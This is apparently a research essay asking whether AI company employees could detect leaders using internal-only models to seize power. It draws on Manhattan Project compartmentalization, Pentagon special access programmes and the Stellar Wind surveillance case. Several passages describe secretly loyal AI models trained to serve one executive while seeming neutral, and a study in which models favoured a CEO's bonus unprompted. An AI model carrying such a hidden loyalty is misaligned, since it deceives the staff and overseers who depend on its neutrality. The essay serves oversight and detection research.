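# Could AI company employees detect misuse by their own leaders? Compartmentalized projects and internal-only AI deployments

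## What would employees have to notice?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a small number of executives run each one. Researchers have begun to ask what would stop these executives from using their models to take political power. A common answer is that the companies' own engineers and researchers would notice, and some would refuse to help or would go to the board, a regulator or the press.

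That answer assumes employees would find out about the misuse. A law against firing whistleblowers doesn't help an engineer report wrongdoing they don't know about, even if they work near it. Employees can decide whether to report misuse only after detecting it, meaning that they have evidence good enough to act on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group could seize a state with advanced AI, treats whistleblower protection as a failsafe for when other kinds of transparency fail. Where information about a company's AI is too sensitive to publish, it recommends sharing the information with several trusted groups, and lists "a significant number of employees" first.

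### Power grabs, lawful ambition and ordinary secrecy

A leadership power grab is an attempt by the people who run an AI company to use its AI to gain illegitimate power over a state or society. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By that definition, the heads of large AI companies already have a good deal of power and regularly seek more, mostly by lawful means such as raising money, outbidding rivals for talent and lobbying legislators. A power grab is illegitimate because it bypasses the elections, courts and legislatures that would otherwise limit their power.

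Great wealth alone does not count as a power grab. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* distinguishes power grabs, in which people use AI to seize control of existing institutions, from economic forces that make someone rich enough to influence or bypass those institutions. Davidson and colleagues also set aside the case of a company that outgrows the state by lawfully buying most of what is for sale. That result might be just as bad for everyone else, but employees would have no hidden plot to discover.

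The definition also excludes ordinary secrecy and misconduct. Companies hide unreleased products and training methods from competitors, and often from most of their own employees. Executives sometimes commit fraud or mislead customers about safety. Staff may have good reason to report such things, but secrecy or misconduct alone isn't much evidence that someone is trying to take over a government.

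Employees who watch only for crimes could miss the early stages of a power grab. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military coup as an abrupt and illegal shift of power, but adds that when a head of state removes checks on their own office one at a time, it is hard to say when the coup took place. A company's leaders could move just as gradually. Davidson and colleagues point out that some misuse of this kind shades into legal activities such as lobbying, and that some of the most dangerous preparatory steps may be legal. They also think the most likely culprit starts out wanting something more modest than control of a state. If so, employees may see the early stages before anyone, including the executive, thinks of them as a power grab.

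### Models the public cannot use

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company also releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term more narrowly, for systems available only to the developer. Misuse of these systems is harder to detect because no customer, journalist or academic can try them. A company can have a system long before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine in late 2022, more than a year before making it public.

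The internal version may also behave differently. Before release, companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A helpful-only model lacks this training and complies with whatever the user asks. AI companies use such models in their research, and according to Davidson and colleagues, many employees had access to them as of April 2025. An executive who wanted help with something illegitimate could therefore use a helpful-only model instead of having to trick another model out of its refusals.

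Another thing to watch is compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run their models. A company with more compute can run more copies of a model or let each copy work longer on a problem. For example, the score of OpenAI's o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from around 20% to around 80% as OpenAI gave it more compute to answer with. Whoever divides up a company's chips therefore also decides how much AI labour each project gets and how good that labour is.

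### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues name three developments that would make a coup easier, and each would look different to the staff.

One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Rulers and executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI could replace many of those people. The loyalty could be open. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management says these would hurt productivity and leaves them out. The system later follows unethical but legal instructions, including some that prepare for a coup. Employees in this scenario know exactly what the company has built but have no sign of how someone will eventually use it.

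A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency, deliberately trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an AI company executive as a possible beneficiary. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* includes the developer among those who don't know about the loyalty. If the beneficiary is the developer's own chief executive, the loyalty is hidden from the rest of the company, including the colleagues who build, test and use the model every day.

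Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to narrow access as models become more dangerous, and they worry that the restrictions would not bind senior leaders. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and could direct extra compute to their own projects. Employees might well know that a model existed and that they were not allowed to use it, but they might not know how capable it was, because the people with access could understate its abilities.

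The three factors reinforce each other. A leader whose AI workforce openly obeys them could order it to train a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. If nobody else had AI of similar quality, others would be poorly placed to find that loyalty.

### An executive and a few trusted researchers

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next-generation model, and no one oversees how they use it. Over time they begin to use it to consolidate power and pursue personal ends, perhaps by design or through a slow drift from uses that were harmless at first. The model can write persuasive material, identify people's psychological weak points and help run complicated schemes. Stix and colleagues stress that older kinds of corporate abuse usually needed human intermediaries and left a paper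 trail. In this scenario, a few people could use the model to do what once took a department, so the employees who might have witnessed the abuse would no longer be involved.

A company could plausibly limit a new model to a small group just because it fears leaks to competitors. Stix and colleagues can imagine arrangements in which only the top executives, not the board, have access, or even only the chief executive does.

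The rest is hypothetical, as are the three risk factors in the form that would threaten a state. Nobody has publicly documented an attempt by an AI company's leaders to seize power in this way. On AXRP, Davidson called the corporate version of the threat speculative because it lacked precedent. His closest example was the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country, and he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) does not estimate how many leaders would try, and it says that all three risk factors required AI far beyond what existed at the time. More than a year later, *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI models, still judged that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for the most sophisticated secret loyalties, though it expected that they might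 gain these capabilities in the near future.

According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train simple secret loyalties into models that anyone can download, and one publicly deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, found that AI models "reporting" to a chief executive were more likely to recommend cutting investment when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings. The effect disappeared when the bonus depended on something the cut would not affect. This is much less serious than a coup, but it matters for detection because nobody had told the models to favour the boss, so an employee looking for such an order would not have found one.

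### Four places to hide

Leaders attempting misuse would need people, a model, chips, and usually some route to influence outside the company. They could hide the misuse in any of these.

- **A restricted team.** Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person learns only the part needed for their own work. Under a need-to-know rule, seniority alone gets nobody in; a person needs a specific work reason, and someone has to read them in, which means formally admit them to knowledge of the project. Everyone else sees a code name at most.
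- **An internal model.** Colleagues may use the same model for months without seeing what the executive asks of it, or what standing instructions the executive's copy runs under.
- **A partnership.** The company may give a government agency, a military contractor or another firm access to a model under a contract that few employees have read. Much of what follows then happens on the partner's premises.
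- **A compute allocation.** Leaders can assign chips to a project under a vague or misleading label. Since no model runs without chips, misuse in any of the other three places should leave some mark here too.

All four are normal parts of the business, and some are there for safety. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend splitting model development between separate teams, so that no one person can give a model a secret loyalty without the others noticing. On AXRP, Davidson also argued for separating the people who train a model from those who test it, since anyone who has seen the tests can train a model to pass them. An employee who treated every restriction on access as a warning sign would nearly always be wrong, and would be objecting to some of the protections against the misuse they feared.

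### From a trace to usable evidence

For an employee to detect a power grab, four things have to go right.

1. **Trace.** The act leaves something behind: a log entry, a contract, a bill for electricity, a colleague's memory of a meeting.
2. **Visibility.** Someone outside the inner group can see it.
3. **Recognition.** That person understands what it means.
4. **Corroboration.** They can check it against something independent, so that the case does not rest on one person's suspicion.

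Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of detection is the product of four conditional probabilities. To use illustrative numbers, if each step has an 80% chance of success, detection succeeds about 41% of the time. If the chance of recognition drops to 10% and the rest stay at 80%, the figure falls to about 5%, and better record-keeping would not raise it much. A large staff helps because more people have a chance to see something, but it helps less than the headcount suggests, because an access rule that shuts out one engineer usually shuts out many others for the same reason.

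An engineer who looks after a company's chips might notice that a project with a code name and a short access list has started to use a sizeable share of them. If the engineer asks what the project is for, a manager might say that a small team is using an unreleased helpful-only model to find security holes in a government customer's systems, and that a leak would show attackers where to look.

The engineer can see part of the trace the project leaves: how many chips it uses, at what hours, and who is on the list. They can't see the requests the team sends to the model or the model's answers.

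The engineer would struggle to recognize misuse because the security explanation is plausible. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies first give powerful hacking abilities only to the people who secure critical systems. They also note that defensive and offensive work can look very alike, since a defender has to find a vulnerability before patching it. An honest security project would probably also have a code name, a short access list and a manager reluctant to say more. Suppose that one such project in a thousand is a cover for misuse. If the engineer's observations are equally likely in either case, the probability of misuse stays at one in a thousand. Even a detail ten times as likely under misuse would raise it only to about 1%.

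So the engineer needs corroboration, but colleagues on the same team can provide little because they see the same chip records. The engineer might learn more by finding out whether the company's head of security has heard of the project, whether the government customer exists and ordered this work, and whether the team's requests to the model concern software or instead concern legislators and journalists. A discrepancy in any of these would be much stronger evidence than the code name. But the engineer has no right to see the requests or the contract, and an honest head of security who knows about the project might give the same refusal to discuss it as a dishonest one.

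Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose who is using their AI systems, for what purpose, and with how much compute. The engineer knows the amount of compute and the names of some users, but knows the purpose only from the manager's account.

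## How do secret defence programmes keep their own workers from knowing the whole?

The engineer in the last example could see a project's chips but had only a manager's word for its purpose. Similarly, few of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs, knew what their work was for. The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. Because turnover was high, the total number who had worked on it by the end of the war was much larger. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts it at about half a million, or one American in 250.

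### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, applied the need-to-know rule to everyone, including army officers and members of Congress. The project's regulations also required managers to organise staff into small teams and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the others' work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history.

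Groves wrote afterwards that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". He thought this protected the secret and made people more efficient, because they worked on their own tasks instead of satisfying their scientific curiosity. A manager can use the efficiency argument to refuse to answer almost any question, even when spying is not a concern.

To keep workers from guessing a plant's purpose from its drawings, the army also split up the blueprints so that each person saw as little as possible of the overall design. It did not let suppliers make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and it told plant managers to divide their orders for raw materials among several firms. It gave code names to places, materials and even people. Plutonium became "94", and the physicist Arthur Compton became "A. H. Comas".

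The Manhattan Project's main production sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Most workers knew only about their own site, and generally did not know exactly what their own plant made. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials made up a plausible but misleading account of the process and the product, and warned workers that they were sharing it only to help them do their jobs. This was probably more effective than saying nothing, since people who think they already know the secret have less reason to keep asking.

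Security officers had few facts to offer, so they asked workers to accept the secrecy on faith, out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. An AI company probably could not count on so much trust in peacetime.

Construction workers who had never heard of the bomb could hardly have resigned over it, and Hanford's personnel records are consistent with this. Turnover among the site's construction workers averaged 20% a month, with three resignations for each dismissal. Wellerstein lists the recorded reasons for resigning, such as illness, another job, poor working conditions and the draft. The percentages add up to 100, and none of the categories is an objection to the bomb, though the clerks may not have had a category for that. The physicist Leo Szilard, who did know about the bomb, circulated a petition within the project against using it in the summer of 1945.

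### Why Los Alamos relaxed the rule

Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, worked differently. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve the hardest problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Oppenheimer sought a middle ground in his June 1943 memo between the free exchange most of the scientists wanted and the compartmentalization Groves wanted.

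This openness did not extend outside the laboratory. The site was remote, and the army censored its mail. In the same month as the memo, Groves, Oppenheimer and Compton agreed that Los Alamos and the project's Chicago laboratory could exchange only information that would help the work at both places. They ruled out anything about production reactors, weapons or schedules, and named the people allowed to take part. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive matters.

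It's hard to say how many people knew the project's purpose. Los Alamos and its related sites employed a couple of thousand people at most, less than 2% of the peak workforce. Not all of them knew everything, and some scientists in Chicago and elsewhere also knew about the bomb. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project.

Los Alamos suggests that compartmentalization is easier to impose on people who run a known process than on people who have to invent something. A company's leaders would have the same difficulty if they needed many researchers to develop a new capability in secret, but less if the capability already existed or if AI could do most of the research.

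### Did it work?

People who worked on the project disagreed about compartmentalization, and so have its historians. The National Counterintelligence Center thinks the practice probably drew more criticism from both groups than any other part of the security system.

Part of the dispute is about whether compartmentalization slowed the project. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said nobody realised that it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the relevant facts "were in a different compartment". Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and complained that the policy was like working with three hands tied behind his back. James Franck, who also disliked the restrictions, conceded in September 1945 that the army had been right to be unrelenting, but he thought the policy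 had wasted talent and time. Groves claimed that it had made people more efficient. None of these men was neutral, and nobody can test their claims by rerunning the project without the policy.

The scientists' complaints are also weak evidence about the factories. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that histories have emphasized the scientists' performance, especially at Los Alamos, whereas Groves understood that their work was only one of many critical parts. A plant operator who had to keep a dial within a certain range may have done the job just as well without knowing why.

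The dispute is also about how well compartmentalization kept secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* draws on a declassified volume of the project's own history, which records more than 1,500 leaks of information to unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, but the spying was more serious. Soviet agents obtained information from laboratories in Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. The most useful came from Los Alamos, where compartmentalization was loosest. Sources there included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, and David Greenglass, an army sergeant. The project's counterintelligence agents did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

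The Soviet government learned a great deal about the atomic bomb, while most of the workers in Tennessee learned very little. Compartmentalization can fail to stop a determined spy and still keep workers from understanding their own work. The second result matters more for employees trying to detect misuse by their leaders.

### Money, missing papers and people who asked

Groves could hide the purpose of the plants much better than their size. By June 1943, staff of Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war spending were asking about the Hanford plant near Pasco, Washington. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman. *Truman* (2005), a blog post, reproduces a transcript in which Stimson called the plant part of a very important secret development and said that only "two or three men in the whole world" knew about it, and Truman replied, "Well, all right then."

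Stimson was exaggerating, since three other men were negotiating the exchange of information between Chicago and Los Alamos that same month. Truman had no way to check, and Stimson had the authority to ask for his trust. The committee may have remained interested. Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that it was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, and the government's Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman did not receive a full briefing on the bomb until 25 April 1945, when he was already president.

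The Manhattan Project first drew its money from the army's general engineering budget. By early 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help from Congress. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how these few legislators got $800 million through Congress under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates and found that nobody asked what the phrase meant.

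Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the House committee that approves spending, was harder to satisfy. He liked to visit military sites to look for waste, and he became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the army would not let him in or tell him why. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson about rumours that scientists were "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin. He threatened to oppose the project's funding and make the rumours public. Stimson and another congressman persuaded him to hold back by promising him a visit. In May, Groves showed Engel and four colleagues around Oak Ridge for two days, and they went home ready to support the budget.

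Stimson asked Truman to trust him and gave Engel partial access. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for the government, had recommended something like the second method in February 1942. Wellerstein recounts that the navy did not want to clear a physicist with supposedly radical politics. Bush replied that it might be better to admit scientists who seemed risky, because the government could then bind them with a secrecy oath and watch them. Admitting someone to a secret project gives them information but also restricts whom they can discuss it with. An employee who asks too many questions about a restricted project might find it easiest to get an answer by accepting the same restriction.

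Besides money, the project left another clue in view, the sudden lack of scientific papers. In April 1940 a committee of American scientists began persuading colleagues not to publish sensitive work on uranium fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a secret nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. According to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western project, and the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943.

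Many people could read the journals, but Flyorov had discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, so he knew what the journals should have contained. A group of Indian scientists who visited the United States in early 1945 likewise asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed security officers looked for a leak, the visitors said they had deduced the plant's purpose, as any technical person might. These outsiders had a better chance of recognizing the project than a plant worker with no training in physics. The same may be true at an AI company, where a researcher might see why it matters that colleagues have stopped discussing a topic, while an office manager would not notice that they had stopped.

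American officials knew that silence could attract attention. When they asked the press to avoid mentioning atomic energy, the Office of Censorship persuaded Groves to let newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some harmless local news, because no coverage at all would have looked stranger. In a later example from the blog Restricted Data, officials cut a sentence about a problem with Hanford's reactors from their published account of the project, but the Russian edition included it word for word.

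Neither kind of clue revealed much by itself. Truman's staff knew there was an expensive plant but not what it made. Flyorov's inference became much stronger once spies had confirmed it. Journals can also stop covering a subject for ordinary reasons, such as physicists leaving to work on radar during a war.

### Special access programmes

The Manhattan Project became a model for later secret programmes. Its closest modern equivalent is the special access programme, which the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) defines as a set of security measures stricter than those normally required for information at the same classification level. The department may use one when particular information faces an exceptional threat and normal protection would not be enough, or when a statute requires it. The programmes are nested, with "umbrellas" divided into compartments and sub-compartments,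 and each of these counts as a programme.

The policy limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary". Each person must have a valid need to know, hold the right security clearance, pass any further personnel checks, and be someone who will contribute to the programme's execution or oversight. Once officials approve an access request, they read the person in, which the department calls indoctrination. A central office keeps a single record of who has access to which programme. Officials may also use random polygraph tests.

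The 2024 policy allows some of the openness that Oppenheimer favoured. It lets people who need to know about one programme see similar information in related ones, so that they can collaborate and innovate.

How much an outsider can notice depends partly on whether the government admits that a programme exists. It may openly admit to an acknowledged programme, but the existence of an unacknowledged programme is itself classified, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. People working on an unacknowledged programme can't tell colleagues that there is something they are unable to discuss, so they need a cover story to explain how they spend their time. A colleague who believes the cover story may never learn that there was a secret to ask about.

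Some unacknowledged programmes are also "waived", meaning that the Secretary of Defense has exempted them from the usual reports to Congress on national security grounds. A waiver mainly reduces the number of outsiders who could catch a problem missed by colleagues not working on the programme. It makes no obvious difference to those colleagues, who did not know about the programme anyway.

People with access to classified programmes sign nondisclosure agreements, but the law limits what some of these can forbid. Under one section of the U.S. Code, secrecy agreements for the activities it covers may not bar disclosures to Congress, or disclosures to an authorised official that are essential to reporting a crime. Defense Department policy, however, forbids contractors and their employees to give special access material to members of Congress without the central office's approval, and it requires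 government staff to notify that office when they brief a member. An employee with a concern might reasonably be unsure which route was open.

### Who outside the programme knows?

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Defense Department from starting a special access programme until 30 days after it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress, with their defence subcommittees. The section also required annual reports on each programme's purpose, milestones and cost, but according to a note in the Code, this requirement ended on 31 December 2021. The department's 2024 policy still directs an office to coordinate annual reviews and meet Congress's reporting requirements.

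When the Secretary waives a report, the law still requires the department to give the information, and a justification for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight legislators who may learn of a waived programme. An Air Force directive (2017) also lists the committees' staff directors, and includes the intelligence committees. About as many legislators knew of the Manhattan Project in 1944, but Stimson told them because he needed money, not because they had a legal right to know.

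Another section of the U.S. Code covers secret programmes in some other parts of government. It bars an agency from spending anything on such a programme until the agency's head has briefed congressional leaders.

The department also has its own checks. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) assigns each programme to a senior official, who must keep the work within its approved scope and review each year whether it still needs special protection. The department's financial chief leads reviews of the programmes' budgets, and a separate office analyses their costs. Auditors can get the access they need without being briefed in detail on everything else. Inspectors from the department's inspector general must be granted access under the same rules as everyone else, but oversight counts as a valid reason to grant it.

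Much of this oversight still answers to the Secretary of Defense. The deputy secretary chairs the committee that governs the programmes, and the head of the central office reports to the deputy secretary. An official at that level who intended misuse could influence both the programme and many of the people checking it. But the Secretary cannot dismiss members of Congress, and Congress controls the budget. The 2024 rules also include procedures for giving access to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

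These formal rights have not always been enough to catch misuse, but they mean that employees are not the only possible witnesses. Even if compartmentalization keeps all the staff of a special access programme from seeing the whole, a few cleared people outside the chain of command should still know that it exists and roughly what it costs. In the Manhattan Project, Groves controlled access, Stimson handled the awkward questions, and both answered to a president who knew what the money was for. By contrast, a chief executive who starts a restricted project inside a company may be able to choose who joins it, decide how much the board hears, and answer any engineer who asks about the chips.

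## How has misuse inside secret programmes come to light?

President George W. Bush had similar control over one secret surveillance programme. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, he authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some telephone calls and emails into and out of the United States without a court order. The programme, code-named Stellar Wind, also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally required the government to get an order from a special court first.

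Stellar Wind was not a power grab, and many of the people who ran it seem to have thought it lawful. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse, but senior Justice Department lawyers later concluded that parts of the programme had no legal basis. The case is unusually well documented because Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to work out who had known what, and when. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) presents their findings, and much of a longer classified version (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) has since become public.

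### Three thousand people with access

By January 2007 the NSA had cleared 3,033 people for the programme, according to a leaked draft report by the NSA Inspector General. Of these, 1,936 worked at the NSA, 467 at the FBI and 460 at the CIA.

Only 64 of the people admitted to the surveillance programme worked at the Justice Department, and most of them were admitted late. The president decided whether to admit anyone who did not help run the surveillance. Until May 2003 he admitted only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI: Attorney General John Ashcroft, the head of the office that handled FISA warrants, and a lawyer named John Yoo. Ashcroft approved the programme's legality on the day he first learned of it. Yoo wrote the legal opinions defending it by himself, although lawyers in his office, the Office of Legal Counsel, normally checked each other's work. Yoo's supervisor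 had no access and learned from the news media what Yoo had been working on.

The people who carried out the surveillance saw little of its legal basis. The vice president's counsel, David Addington, twice refused to let NSA officials read Yoo's opinion, though he read a few paragraphs of it to the agency's top lawyer over the telephone. Most of the NSA's operations staff could not see the president's authorisation either. Even the manager who approved the targets for interception had to rely on the agency's lawyers to explain the rules. The NSA Inspector General identified this as a main cause of two early violations. At the CIA, the analysts who wrote the threat assessments supporting each renewal did not at first know what the assessments were for.

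Thousands of people therefore knew that the surveillance existed, but very few could compare what the NSA was doing with what Yoo's legal opinion said it could do. The NSA's lawyers knew what the agency was doing, but nobody would show them or the inspector general the legal theory behind it. The lawyers and the inspector general said they had been able to judge the programme's legality for themselves, though the inspector general found the refusal "odd".

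Outside overseers had similar trouble. The White House did not give the NSA's inspector general access to the programme until August 2002, ten months after it began. Officials briefed members of Congress and their staff 17 times before the press revealed the programme. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, recalled that nobody at his briefings told the agency to stop. The FISA court's presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, went to the White House to read a letter from Yoo about the programme's legality, but could not keep a copy or take notes. She later wrote that the letter gave a broad overview of the legal authority without analysing the specifics.

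### Odd paperwork

James Baker, who ran the Justice Department's warrant office, was one of the three officials admitted to the programme early, but only because he had already come across it. According to the department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2009), an FBI colleague told Baker a few weeks after the September 11 attacks that there was "something spooky going on". The government appeared to be intercepting communications without FISA orders, and some people at the FBI were getting nervous.

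Several weeks later Baker was checking a warrant application and noticed a passage about connections between telephone numbers that lacked the usual explanation of where the information had come from. The lawyer handling the case told him that nobody at the FBI would explain, except to call it a "special collection". Baker refused to let the application go to the court. A senior official then pressed the White House to admit Baker to the programme, and by January 2002, about three months after it began, he knew what it was.

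Being admitted to the programme also restricted what Baker could do, as it had for some of the people who asked questions about the Manhattan Project. Ashcroft signed an order forbidding him to tell the court, or anyone else at the department, about it. When another application arrived with the same unexplained material, Baker refused to sign it, and a colleague took it to a judge instead. Addington said Baker should be fired for insubordination. But by the end of the month, the White House had agreed to brief the court's presiding judge.

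Keeping the secret from everyone else in Baker's office led to more odd paperwork. Baker had to ask his lawyers to compile lists from their cases, and sometimes to change their applications, without telling them why. Some were so uncomfortable that a manager had to reassign their cases. The manager began calling the affected cases "AG-KK only" because only Ashcroft could sign the applications and only Kollar-Kotelly would receive them. Another senior lawyer, David Kris, wrote in a memo that he knew the code name Stellar Wind but was "wholly unaware of the nature and scope of the program". Officials had refused his request for a briefing.

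Thomas Tamm began working in the office in 2003. He prepared warrant applications and held a clearance above top secret but had no access to Stellar Wind, according to Isikoff's *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle* (*Newsweek*, 2008). *Ex-DOJ Lawyer Says He Leaked News of Warrantless Wiretaps*, in the ABA Journal, reports that he thought the programme's rules appeared to hide it from the court that was supposed to oversee such surveillance. When he asked colleagues about it, one told him not to go there and added, "I assume what they are doing is illegal" (quoted in emptywheel's *Thomas Tamm to Vaughn Walker*). Another thought the attorney general might be indicted.

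So at least three lawyers in one office suspected that something was seriously wrong, but none of them could check. In 2004 Tamm called the *New York Times* from a pay phone in a subway station. He gave the reporters a lead, and they found other people who could help confirm it. The paper published its story in December 2005, eighteen months after his call, citing several anonymous sources. By then Stellar Wind had run for more than four years.

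Whistleblowers Blog reported that the government investigated Tamm and closed the case without charges. Disciplinary officials later accused him of an ethics violation for going to the press instead of to his superiors, including Ashcroft. PBS's *Whistleblower Facing Ethics Charges Over NSA Leak* notes that Ashcroft had already approved the programme. Any explanation Tamm got from him would therefore not have been independent.

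### Two new lawyers

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003, and the White House chose another department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to advise Ashcroft on the programme. Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October. Philbin argued that Goldsmith needed access, and Addington granted it in November.

Both men found serious problems in Yoo's opinions. Yoo had argued that Congress had not clearly meant FISA to restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. But FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. Yoo mentioned neither this provision nor *Youngstown*, a leading Supreme Court case on how far a president can act against the wishes of Congress.

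Goldsmith and Philbin also found that Yoo had not accurately described some of what the NSA was doing, so his opinions could not show that those activities were legal. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the programme under a mistaken impression until the two lawyers explained this to him.

Baker had noticed legal flaws almost two years earlier. When he first read Yoo's opinion, he was surprised that it did not cite *Youngstown*, but, he told DOJ OIG, he lacked the legal staff to challenge it. Goldsmith's position was much stronger, since he ran the office that had issued the opinion. He could also bring in allies, though he wrote in his notes that Addington and the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, "bristle[d]" when he asked the White House to admit the new deputy attorney general, James Comey, to the programme.

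In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, Comey was acting in his place and refused to approve the programme's next renewal. Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the papers to Ashcroft's hospital room, where Ashcroft told them that Comey was now the attorney general. The next day Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's signature instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the director of the FBI all drafted letters about resigning. On 17 March, after speaking to Comey and the FBI director, Bush agreed to modify some parts of the surveillance and stop others.

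Stellar Wind had run for 29 months by then. According to the Offices of Inspectors General, the Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the first legal review, and found that the flaws in that review became apparent after additional lawyers gained access to the programme. None of this was public at the time.

### A locked room in San Francisco

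Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, learned from his manager that the NSA was coming to interview a colleague for a "special job", according to *NSA Interviews AT&T Employees For A "Special Job" at AT&T*, a timeline entry by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

From 2003 Klein ran a room in an AT&T building in San Francisco where the company's fibre-optic cables connected to the wider internet. Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) recounts that the same cables ran down one floor to Room 641A, which only employees with NSA clearances could enter. Beside that room was a splitter, a device that divides the light in a cable to copy whatever the cable carries.

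Klein could tell without entering the room that a copy of the traffic was going into it. He took his evidence to EFF in January 2006, a month after the *New York Times* story. EFF's *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* (2006) announced the partial unsealing of his testimony and supporting documents in its lawsuit against AT&T. J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the US communications regulator, reviewed the evidence for EFF and concluded that the room's equipment was well suited to large-scale surveillance. In December 2008 the judge in the case had not yet ruled on a new law that gave telephone companies immunity.

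Cables and equipment lists can show what a system can do, but not whose messages the NSA read or what legal authority it claimed. They also don't prove that the room was part of Stellar Wind. The NSA Inspector General describes equipment on companies' premises that received targeting instructions directly from the NSA, but identifies the companies only by letter.

The same draft shows that the NSA had to deal with only a few people at the companies. Within days of the president's authorisation, NSA staff met separately with officials from three companies, choosing officials who already held high-level clearances, and all three companies agreed to help. Together the companies could give the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. Hayden needed White House approval before clearing the companies' outside lawyers. Klein was not one of the people the NSA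 dealt with, but he looked after the cables that the programme depended on.

### Suspicious spending

In 1983 a secret US Army unit called Yellow Fruit operated behind a fake consulting firm in the Virginia suburbs of Washington. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan, appeared to have retired from the army to run the firm. According to LittleSis' *James Longhofer*, an online database profile that is not an especially strong source, the unit belonged to a special operations division that the army hid from many of its generals and from civilian Pentagon leaders.

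William Golden, a warrant officer in the unit, accused a superior of financial impropriety. He was well placed to do so because Duncan had told him to audit the firm's records. According to a court opinion quoted in LittleSis' *William Golden*, Golden got the Duncans' charge card records without a court order, partly because he thought asking for one might expose the cover. Witnesses disagreed about how he got them.

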